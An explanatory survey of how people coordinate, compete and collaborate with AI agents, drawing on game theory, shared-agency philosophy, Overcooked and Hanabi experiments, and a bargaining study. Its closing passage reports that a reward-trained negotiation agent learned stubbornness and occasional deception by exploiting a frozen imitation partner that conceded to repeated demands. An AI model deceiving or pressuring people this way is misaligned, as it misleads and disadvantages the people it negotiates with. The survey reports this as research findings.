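# Collaboration and competition between people and AI dialogue systems, and what a cooperative agent needs

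## Coordinating, competing and collaborating with an AI

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Many such systems only take an order or answer a question. Others have to act alongside the person over many steps, such as by bargaining over who gets what, making alliances in a board game, or helping to draft a document for someone who keeps changing their mind. The outcome then depends partly on good answers and partly on how the system's choices combine with those of the person, whose aims, knowledge and habits the system can only infer.

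Several fields study that combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how rational players' strategic choices produce outcomes, which are judged by each player's preferences and which perhaps none of them intended. Philosophers and psychologists ask what makes something a joint action. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms ask what an automated system must do before people can work with it.

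A person can coordinate, compete or collaborate with an AI system. Payoffs, the numbers that measure how much each party values each outcome, are enough to distinguish coordination from competition, but not to identify collaboration.

### What the payoffs settle

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, sorts interactions by how far the parties' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one party's payoff also raises the other's, while in a game of pure conflict it lowers the other's. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range in between. The tables below show how these games differ when two parties have two choices each. Each cell lists the person's payoff first and the machine's second.

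When a person and a delivery robot meet in a narrow corridor, they can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Otherwise they block each other.

| Common interest | Robot keeps left | Robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Person keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither party wants anything that the other does not want, and still the game is not trivial, because it has two equally good solutions and the payoffs give no hint which to pick. If the robot keeps left with probability *p*, keeping left earns the person *p* on average and keeping right earns 1 − *p*, so the person should go left exactly when *p* is above one half. Everything hangs on the forecast of the partner. (An agent that trains by self-play, with copies of itself, can settle on a convention that its copies share and people do not, which is one reason such agents can do badly with human partners.)

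Now the person hides a coin in one hand, and a program guesses which.

| Zero-sum | Program guesses left | Program guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Person hides it in the left | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Person hides it in the right | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so one side wins what the other loses. The person does not need to predict the program's choice here, because picking a hand at random, with equal chances, gives an average payoff of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 whatever the program does. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists this worst-case guarantee among the reasons why two-player zero-sum games suited early research. A computer can also find the safe strategy efficiently. Equilibrium strategies (those from which neither side gains by deviating alone) are interchangeable too, so it does not matter if the two players have different equilibria in mind. It does matter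 in the corridor, where a person who follows one good solution and a robot that follows the other walk into each other. Much of the progress in game-playing AI, at chess, go and two-player poker, came in zero-sum games, which give an agent no chance to learn to cooperate.

In an example of the mixed case, the person and an AI agent acting for another firm each promise to share sales data for a joint forecast. Each can then keep the promise or hold back the useful part.

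| Mixed-motive | Agent keeps its promise | Agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Person breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a person and an agent both do better if they both keep their promises than if they both break them. But if the agent keeps its promise with probability *q*, the person earns 3*q* on average by keeping theirs and 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, by breaking it. Breaking therefore always earns 1 + *q* more, and this advantage grows as the agent becomes more trustworthy. Predicting the agent's behavior more accurately doesn't remove the incentive to break a promise. The parties need a way to bind themselves, or a future in which breaking a promise now leaves them worse off later.

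Most interactions involve mixed motives. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that there are 144 distinct two-by-two games if we count only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two can typically gain by joining forces against the third. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore argues that skill at zero-sum games is unlikely to lead to machines that leave people better off, and that games of pure common interest come closer but avoid the harder problems.

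### What collaboration adds

An assistant could want exactly what its user wants and still not be a collaborator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* begins its analysis with an example of this difference that the philosopher John Searle gave in 1990. People scattered around a park all run to the only shelter when it starts to rain, and they may coordinate to avoid collisions. In a second case, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a piece set in that park. Only the dancers are doing something together, even though an observer would see identical behaviour in both cases. Searle attributed the difference to intention, since each dancer runs as part of what "we" are doing.

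In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) explains the difference by describing what acting together requires. Each participant must have the goal of acting together, and both must know that they share it. Each must also fit their role to the other's. Because either may be tempted to drop out, people often begin with a short exchange such as "Want to?" "Sure." This creates a joint commitment, which entitles each of them to rebuke the other for not doing their part. The picnickers have made no such commitment, so one who stops to tie a shoelace lets nobody down.

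People who share a goal can still fail if their plans for reaching it conflict. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, two people each intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. Bratman therefore adds that the partners must intend their sub-plans to mesh, meaning that both sets can succeed at once. Meshing by luck is not enough, because if conditions change, the partners may have no disposition to make their sub-plans fit again. Formal theories of such shared plans later guided planning systems such as TRIPS and COLLAGEN.

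Philosophers disagree about who may change a shared plan. Margaret Gilbert holds that changing a joint activity, or leaving it, requires everyone's agreement. Abraham Roth allows each participant to revise it alone when circumstances warrant, and the others then go along unless they think the change is a mistake. An assistant following Gilbert's rule would ask before switching to a better method, while one following Roth's would switch and leave the person to object. Roth's rule is faster, but it is safe only if the person notices the change in time.

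Matching payoffs are neither necessary nor sufficient for collaboration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that legislators from rival parties can write a law together even when each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. It adds that an overly manipulative motive, such as joining in to control one's partner better, may make the activity no longer shared. Whether software can intend or commit in the philosophers' full sense is a separate dispute, but builders can implement the corresponding behaviour by having the system give notice when it cannot do its part and reconsider the plan when its partner objects.

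### Rival uses of the same words

Researchers have not agreed on how to define coordination, cooperation and collaboration. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, adopt three levels from Lee and colleagues (2023). In coordination, the lowest level, people and AI agents synchronise tasks and resources. Cooperation adds negotiation over conflicts between individual and collective goals. In collaboration, the highest level, the parties share authority, make joint decisions over long periods and develop common norms. These levels describe fairly well how a team matures over months, but a higher level is not necessarily better. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which human-AI combinations, on average, did not outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone, although they did show gains in content creation.

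*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots, defines two participants as collaborating if removing one would leave the other unable to complete its own part, and as coordinating if the other could still complete it. This test works well for two robots that lift a heavy module together, but less well for conversation. If a language model could write a whole report unaided, its work with an author who questions every paragraph would count as mere coordination, while the same conversation with a weaker model might count as collaboration. Two robots that lift a load together by following a fixed script would also count as collaborating, although neither can question the plan.

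*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) takes an economic view and divides collaboration into coordination, which manages the dependencies between activities, and cooperation, which aligns incentives so that each party puts the common goal first. For example, drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use (coordination) and a reason to obey it when they would gain by overtaking (cooperation). *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from evolutionary theory, in which cooperating means accepting a disadvantage to oneself that benefits another. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of human-agent collaboration in science, treats common ground as one dimension of coordination.

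Mannekote (2023), in *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration*, uses "collaborative" most broadly, applying it to tutors, instruction-givers and even opponents, such as a program that bargains with a human. Mannekote acknowledges that other researchers commonly call negotiation non-collaborative, but includes it because collaborators also negotiate when they plan and set goals. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, use a taxonomy that separates negotiation, which is for parties in conflict, from problem-solving, which is joint effort towards a common objective. They also sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" and found that the term covered five distinct types of team, so a finding about one type may not carry over to another.

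From here on, coordination means choosing actions that fit together when both parties want the same outcome. Competition means interaction in which one party's gain is wholly or partly the other's loss, so most bargaining is competition within a mixed-motive interaction. Collaboration means joint work on a shared goal, under a plan that both parties can question and change. Cooperation means acting for joint benefit, even when acting selfishly would bring a larger short-term gain. Readers can apply these definitions by looking at the payoffs and at what the parties are allowed to say and do about the plan, without first deciding how capable the machine is or how well the team performed. The definitions also cover opponents, which the ladder does not.

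### Form-filling assistants, chatbots and collaborative agents

Mannekote distinguishes collaborative dialogue agents from form-filling assistants and chatbots. A form-filling assistant has no goals of its own. It collects the details needed for a task, such as booking a flight or reserving a table, and carries out the task for the user. A chatbot holds an open-ended conversation without a particular goal. A collaborative agent works with the user towards one or more shared goals, so it has to negotiate those goals and model the user's mind. Under the stricter definition above, a collaborative dialogue agent converses with a person to advance a shared goal, following a plan that both can question and change. This excludes a bargaining bot whose interests oppose the person's.

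The same language-model assistant can now book a table, chat about a film and help plan a wedding, so it makes more sense to classify the conversation than the program. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of interaction, based on 16 interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners in large technology organisations. In one-shot assistance, the user gives a prompt, receives an output and corrects it afterwards. In weak collaboration, the exchange takes many turns, but the user still has to work out what went wrong, supply the missing assumptions and steer the system back. In grounded collaboration, the system helps with that repair by making its assumptions and any misunderstandings visible.

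The number of turns is therefore weak evidence of collaboration, since an hour of re-prompting can look like partnership even when one side does all the repair. Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure performance, and their 16 interviews cannot show how common each pattern is, but evaluators can use their question about who carries the burden of repair to assess any transcript.

### Four things a partner needs

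*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024) illustrates four requirements with a small domestic failure in which none of them is met. Bob and Steve are cleaning two adjacent rooms. Bob plugs in the vacuum cleaner, moves the furniture away from the walls, and leaves for a moment to answer the phone. Steve, who is picking things up off the floor next door, notices the vacuum cleaner, unplugs it and takes it to his own room.

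Above all, they lacked common ground, which is what both parties know, and know that the other knows, for the purpose at hand. Bob knew he was about to do the floor, but even if Steve had silently guessed this, Bob could not have relied on it. It would have been enough for Bob to say "I'm doing this room next" and Steve to reply "OK". Utterances like these, which build or repair common ground, are called grounding acts, and they include clarifying questions.

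Steve also had a poor partner model (an agent's representation of the other party's goals, knowledge and likely actions). The furniture stood away from the walls, which was a clue that someone had started on the floor. With a better model of Bob, Steve would have predicted from this that Bob was coming back.

Predictability is how well a partner can forecast what an agent will do next. Bob was hard to predict because he walked off without a word. Attig and colleagues treat common ground as the precondition for predictability, since people use what they jointly know to anticipate one another. Predictability is desirable only towards one's own side. Stefik points out that football players want their teammates to read them correctly and their opponents to misread them, so an agent built for competition may have learned habits that make it a worse partner.

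Directability is how readily a partner can change what the agent is doing. If Bob comes back and asks for the vacuum cleaner, Steve is directable to the extent that he hands it over without a struggle. An agent can be predictable without being directable. A washing machine, for example, is entirely predictable but hardly directable once the door has locked. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, paired directability with observability, the user's ability to see what the automation is doing and will do next. A person who cannot see what a machine is about to do will not know when to redirect it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey whose subjects include robots that work with people, still names observability, predictability and directability as requirements of joint work.

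In Stefik's happier version, Bob and Steve talk first. They agree to carry the furniture together to protect the rugs, to have one vacuum while the other cleans the windows, and to start in the room where the vacuum cleaner already is. The conversation produces a shared plan, which consists of beliefs and commitments they both hold about who will do what.

### Ten challenges for a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known attempt to turn such observations into requirements for machines. It starts from how people work together. Participants in a joint activity enter into what the article calls a Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. The Compact needs constant renewal, and it obliges each party to correct mistaken assumptions and to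 give notice before dropping out.

Showing everyone the same information does not by itself make it common ground, because people may not know whether the others have noticed it. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called that person to check.

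The ten challenges, in brief:

1. An agent must take part in the Basic Compact. It accepts the joint goals and its own role, helps to maintain common ground, and signals when it cannot or will not go on.
2. It must model the other participants well enough to notice that someone is in trouble, has reached an impasse or has adapted to a disruption.
3. The agent and its human partners must be able to predict one another.
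4. People must be able to direct it. One means is a policy, an explicit limit on the agent's behaviour that people can change at any time without touching its code.
5. It must make its status and intentions obvious. Flight management systems often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.
6. It must observe and interpret the signals that people give, down to pauses and rapid pacing.
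7. It must be able to negotiate goals, above all when the situation changes, and so must be able to represent and modify its own.
8. Its planning must be collaborative: incremental, open to negotiation and always tentative.
9. It must help to manage attention. Automation that silently compensates for ice on a wing can leave the crew unaware of the trouble until it nears its limits, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared.
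10. It must help to keep down the cost of coordination, since signalling and monitoring take everyone's time and energy.

Some of these challenges conflict. An agent that adapts to its user's working style should be a better partner by the second and sixth challenges, but Klein and colleagues warn that adaptability can make it less predictable, and that operators may then hesitate to adapt their own behaviour in return. An agent that reports everything about its status meets the fifth challenge but fails the tenth. Fixed alarm thresholds do not resolve this conflict, because in practice the alarms tend to go off too early or too late. The list also presupposes the Compact it begins with. A bargaining opponent has good reason to conceal its intentions, so the fifth challenge is close to bad advice for a competitive agent.

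Attig and colleagues have since built a questionnaire to measure such qualities, based on eight traits of a good partner in joint activity, including observability, reliability, directability and an awareness of one's own limits. The questionnaire and a companion scale for the sense of being a team distinguished better partners from worse ones in three studies with 409 participants. The studies covered a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision-support system. Both scales measure how cooperative a system seems to its user, so a pleasant but unreliable system might well score higher than it should.

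Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation that existed or was expected soon could enter fully into the Compact that people form with each other. Some future agents might manage a limited version, as a young child or a novice does on a human team, but they would be literal-minded and have little ability to anticipate. Stefik reports that Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass went further in 2007, arguing that if computers cannot have the properties that teamwork requires, the idea of a computer teammate should be replaced by that of a robot as a tool.

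It matters whether a teammate must meet every requirement on the list or only some. A novice who meets half of them can still join a team in a small, supervised role. With a tool, the user must catch every problem, because the tool has no duty to notice any. Stefik judged in 2024 that AI systems still fell short of the ten challenges. By Groom and Nass's standard, much of the weak collaboration described in Vishwarupe and colleagues' interviews is tool use through conversation.

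## Overcooked and Hanabi: coordinating without conversation

Several of the ten challenges, such as negotiating goals and giving notice before dropping out, assume that partners can talk to each other. Researchers have used two games to study what a partner needs when they can't. In Overcooked, a cooking game, players see each other move around a kitchen but cannot talk. In Hanabi, a card game, they can exchange only a limited number of hints. In both games, teammates share a score, so they have no reason to compete, but two skilled players can still do badly if they misread each other.

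### Learning from copies and learning from people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified Overcooked to test whether an agent that plays very well with copies of itself also plays well with people. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. There are five kitchens, each posing a different problem.

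| Kitchen | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to avoid colliding in a tight space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, since one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup |
| Coordination Ring | Which way round to travel between opposite corners |
| Forced Coordination | How to hand things over, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
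| Counter Circuit | That passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

Two of the agents trained without any human play. One learned by self-play, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn reward. The other learned in a population of agents that played in pairs, and the training program regularly replaced the worst agents with altered copies of the best.

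Carroll and colleagues trained a third agent with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained an imitation model on the first set to predict what a person would do in each situation. The third agent then learned to score as highly as possible with this model as its partner. They trained another imitation model, the "human proxy", on the second set and kept it for testing.

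The self-play and population agents did very well with agents trained the same way but far worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the plain imitation model when it was paired with the proxy instead. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the proxy, and came closer to the performance of a reference agent trained with the proxy. A planning program that computed the best joint plan for both cooks also lost most of its advantage with the proxy, largely because its plan depended on the partner moving without wasting a step.

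Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and had each person play with one of the three learned agents in all five kitchens. The agent that had trained with a human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each of them was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

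The gap was smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapt and the proxy does not. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving point, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. In Coordination Ring it acted as if everyone would circulate in its direction, and it kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The score therefore overstates how well such an agent coordinates, because it includes points earned only because the person worked around it.

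### Why self-play works against people but not beside them

Self-play had already produced agents that beat human experts at go and other competitive games, although those agents had never trained with humans either. Carroll and colleagues attribute the difference to the payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff, as hiding the coin at random does, so a human opponent's mistakes cannot push the agent's average below it. In Carroll and colleagues' illustration, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 because the person blunders. When both players share the payoff, a similar blunder leaves an agent that expected 8 points with 1.

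Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two copies of an agent that settle on A in training earn 10 every time. Switching to B alone would earn nothing, so both keep choosing A and training stops producing new experience. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a zero-sum game, by contrast, self-play keeps producing new experience, because each copy gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses. If the agent trained on the matching game is paired with a person who picks A 30% of the time, it still estimates that it will earn 10, but it earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 on average. An agent that models the person picks B and earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

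Here too, the agent can toss a coin and earn 5 on average whatever the person does, but that is only half of what two coordinated players would get. Even a crude human model can help the agent do better because, as in the corridor, the agent only needs to know which choice the person makes more often. If the model gets this wrong, the agent is back to earning 3.

The figure of 7 is based on the person's habits staying fixed. If the person notices that the agent always picks A and starts picking A as well, both earn 10. This agent can therefore be an excellent partner for anyone who has worked out what it does, roughly as happened with the people who learned to step aside in Cramped Room. Either partner can adapt if they can predict the other, which requires a good partner model for the agent and a predictable agent for the person. If both adapt at the same moment, they can end up with different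 choices again.

### Hanabi: similar scores, very different partners

In Hanabi, the players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a small supply of hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or number in their partner's hand. The game ends early after three wrong plays, and a perfect score is 25. Because hints are limited, good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

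Agents that learn together invent their own meanings for hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which a human would not guess. Such codes are useless with a partner that hasn't learned them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when paired.

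Other-Play is a reinforcement-learning method designed to prevent these private codes. It discourages conventions that rest on an arbitrary choice, such as giving one colour a special meaning. Its agents averaged 24.1 points with themselves and 22.5 with separately trained agents of the same kind, which made them natural candidates for playing with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules and uses common human conventions. Each of 29 adults played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The study compared the agents' scores and the players' answers to questionnaires about trust, teamwork and understanding.

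Scores did not differ significantly between the two partners (*p* = 0.709), but when participants compared the agents directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and thought it more reliable and a better player. They were evenly split only on mental workload, and comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes demanded little effort because people had given up on it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

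Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. All three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, even though each scored more with Other-Play over three games. Their totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35, respectively, with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who called themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that this knowledge becomes useless when they can't understand their partner's play. How predictable an agent is therefore depends on its partner. An Other-Play agent is predictable enough to score 22.5 with another Other-Play agent, but it baffles an expert who expects human conventions.

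The study does not isolate the effect of predictability, however, because it compared only two agents, which differed in conventions, apparent skill and much else. With a sample of 29 people, it could easily have missed a moderate difference in scores. It also could not settle whether people object to agents simply because they are learned.

A larger experiment by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), did settle that. It had 241 people play four games with each of two agents, drawn at random from a pool of eight. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning. At its first level, this method trains an agent to act only on what the game reveals, without reading a private meaning into its partner's moves. Agents at each later level assume a partner from the level below. Other-Play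 again got low ratings, so people in 2021 seem to have objected to what that agent had learned, rather than to learned agents in general.

The human-AI team's final score only weakly predicted how people rated their partner. The correlation was 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was left out, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with unrelated AI agents had no significant correlation with the ratings, although developers often use such scores to decide which agent is ready for people.

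Visible blunders mattered more. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% of the time that card was already known to be unplayable. Agents that more often discarded cards known to be playable were also rated markedly lower, although with only eight agents, other differences between them may partly explain this correlation. Agents with a more varied mix of actions tended to do better. People who want a predictable partner do not necessarily want a repetitive one, since a Hanabi player who discarded on every turn would be perfectly predictable but a very poor partner.

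These results are awkward for a designer, because some moves that look like blunders are good in the long run. Siu and colleagues propose either training an agent to avoid such moves, which may lower its score, or explaining them to the partner beforehand, which takes more communication than Hanabi allows.

### Training with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues' results seemed to show that a cooperative agent needs human data. They considered whether the imitation model had helped only by making the agent cope with a wider range of situations, but thought this unlikely because a population of AI partners had not helped. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that such a population is less varied than it looks, because agents that train together on a shared reward have an incentive to play alike.

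Strouse and colleagues' method, Fictitious Co-Play, keeps the partners apart:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each on its own from a different random starting point, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. The copies stand in for beginners, average players and experts.
3. Freeze all the copies and train a new agent to score as well as it can with every one of them. Since the copies can no longer learn, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

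The unskilled partners were vital. When paired with a proxy that imitates humans, agents trained with the full method made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the training pool held only fully trained agents. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the design of the partners' neural networks did not improve results further. In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with Carroll and colleagues' method, and people preferred it to all of them.

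A pool of this kind still contains only partners that try to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so all the simulated partners learn to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes is unlike any partner the agent trained with, and the agent spoils the tomato soup. The remedy is to add partners with tastes that the game does not reward. The example also shows a limit of the whole approach, because the person and the agent share a score but no longer have quite the same goal.

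Others have looked for better ways to vary the conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) selects training partners that score badly with one another, and guards against partners that do so by deliberate sabotage. In its user study, only the agent trained this way beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, and the evidence was fairly weak (*p* = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, which learns a model of possible partners from simulated play, human play or both, and uses it to generate new training partners.

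### Training across many kitchens

All these methods usually train an agent in a single kitchen. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues wondered whether self-play might work after all if one agent had to play in every kitchen, because it would then need more general habits. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> different solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself, but the kitchen kept changing, so memorising a route was of little use. In 100 new kitchens, agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored nothing, even when they had trained with varied partners.

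Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, neither of which the many-kitchens agent had seen. It outscored Fictitious Co-Play but scored lower than E3T, which had trained in the kitchen used for the test. E3T learns to predict its partner's actions, and it trains with a partner that sometimes acts at random. People still rated the many-kitchens agent higher than E3T on average, and the difference was significant for a version that had some extra training in the test kitchen.

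The many-kitchens agent collided with people less often and got out of their way, even when this lowered the score. It also went along with players who had chosen a poor strategy, which lowered the score further. Whether this is a fault depends on the agent's purpose. It would be odd for an assistant to maximise the number of soups by teaching its user to keep out of the way.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both partners and kitchens, a combination Jha and colleagues had tried without success. They first trained several self-play agents across many kitchens and saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then practised with these frozen partners in constantly changing kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. Doing this well required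 anticipating its partner's move, which encouraged it to learn a model of its partner without anyone programming one.

The agent adapts to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while one pot needs one more onion and a closer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the closer pot, because the partner will probably add the last onion. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot so that at least one soup gets started. Analysis of the network's internal state suggests that the agent tracks how skilled its partner is but doesn't track the partner's intentions in any detail.

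In a study with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five rivals, including the many-kitchens agent and Fictitious Co-Play. People also found it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. The study did not include E3T, which had beaten the many-kitchens agent on score a year earlier. Each person played one short game with each agent, so the results cover first encounters and don't show how a partnership develops.

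### When people reject the higher-scoring partner

People can understand an agent and still not like it. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had people and agents catch moving targets for a joint score. One of the five agents, called Ignorant, maximised its own catch without regard for the person. The other four made concessions, such as keeping their distance or going after targets the person was unlikely to want. Participants reported understanding all five about equally well, but they chose Ignorant in only 20% of comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful.

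When targets were scarce, the teams with Ignorant had the highest joint scores. Teams with Omit, a more considerate agent, scored only slightly lower, and people chose Omit 65% of the time. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's noticeably affected these choices. People seem to have wanted a real share in the work. They preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, also disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing.

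People often prefer the agents they score higher with, as they did with Fictitious Co-Play and with Zhang and colleagues' agent. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) provides the clearest recent example. Its agent tries to infer what its partner is about to do. With 66 human partners, it averaged 476 points, compared with 356 for GAMMA and 370 for another method, GOAT, and 48 of the 66 people ranked it first.

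These cases seem to differ from Ignorant, E3T and Other-Play in how the agent earns its points. An agent that anticipates the person better saves them trouble and raises the score. One that takes over the work, refuses to give way or makes moves its partner can't follow may raise the score just as much, but it leaves the person worse off. This is an inference across different games and questionnaires, and no single experiment has compared all these approaches.

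Developers who look only at the score cannot tell the two apart, so some now record other measures as well. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counted collisions per delivery in games with 40 people. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) asked players about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. Its agent generally got better ratings than other learned agents, but in its three-player games, where people also rated a human teammate, the human's ratings were hard to match.

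## Deal or No Deal: bargaining against a person

In bargaining, each side has its own score and can raise it only by talking, whereas players in Overcooked and Hanabi share one score and can barely communicate. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, showed for the first time that a neural network could learn to bargain in everyday English from examples and rewards, without anyone labelling what each message meant. Their agent, built at Facebook AI Research, was also stubborn and sometimes deceptive, although nobody had programmed it to be.

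### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players must divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that both can see. Each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole set. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10. They chat, then separately record the division they think they agreed on. If the records differ, both score zero. After ten turns they may also stop without a deal, in which case both score zero.

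In one published game, a person and an agent had these values:

| Item | Value to the person | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 books | 2 | 1 |
| Each of 3 hats | 1 | 2 |
| The single ball | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the person takes two books and a hat, which makes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 points. The agent gets one book, two hats and the ball, which makes 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 6 points. If they swap the person's hat for the agent's book, each gives up 1 point and gains 2, so the scores rise to 6 and 7. No further trade helps both. The ball is worth 1 point to either, so handing it over would only move a point from the agent to the person.

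The players therefore have mixed motives. The swap depends on each learning what the other values, but their interests in the ball are directly opposed. Honesty can also weaken a player's position, because admitting that hats hardly matter makes the swap possible but means the player can no longer use them as a bargaining chip. In the actual game, the agent began by asking for all the books and hats, and the final score was 7 points for the agent and 6 for the person.

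### Imitation, reward and planning

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers and trained a network to predict each dialogue word by word, given one player's values. The network wrote fluent English but bargained poorly, because it compromised too readily. One reason is that there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a new one, so a model that picks likely words tends to accept.

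They then used reinforcement learning to improve the agent's own score. The agent bargained with a frozen copy of the imitation model, and after each conversation the training program compared the agent's score with its running average. If the agent scored 8 against an average of 6, the program made the agent's words more likely in future, with the most weight on the last ones. The final word received the full difference of 2 as its weight, and a word 20 steps earlier received 2 × 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.7.

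The other improvement was planning. Since the network had learned to predict both players' messages, it could simulate the rest of a conversation. Before each turn, the agent drafted ten possible messages, played out five continuations of each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The average accounted for the risk that the two sides would record different deals.

An agent that combined reinforcement learning and planning beat the imitation model by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal with it 94% of the time. People were much less willing to accept its terms. The table scores a failed negotiation as zero, except in the last column.

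| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached | Agent's score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues point out that the combined agent outscored its human partners. But it did not earn more than the agent that only imitated people. It got far better terms when it closed a deal, averaging 8.0 points, but it closed deals less often, in 57.2% of negotiations, so its overall average was about 4.6. People averaged 5.8 against the imitating agent and 4.2 against the combined one. Planning without reinforcement learning gave the agent its best score and lowered people's scores much less.

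### How the reward produced stubbornness, drift and deceit

People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that wouldn't compromise. The frozen imitation model that the agent trained against rarely walked away. It tended to concede when the agent repeated a demand in slightly different words, so the agent learned to repeat its demands.

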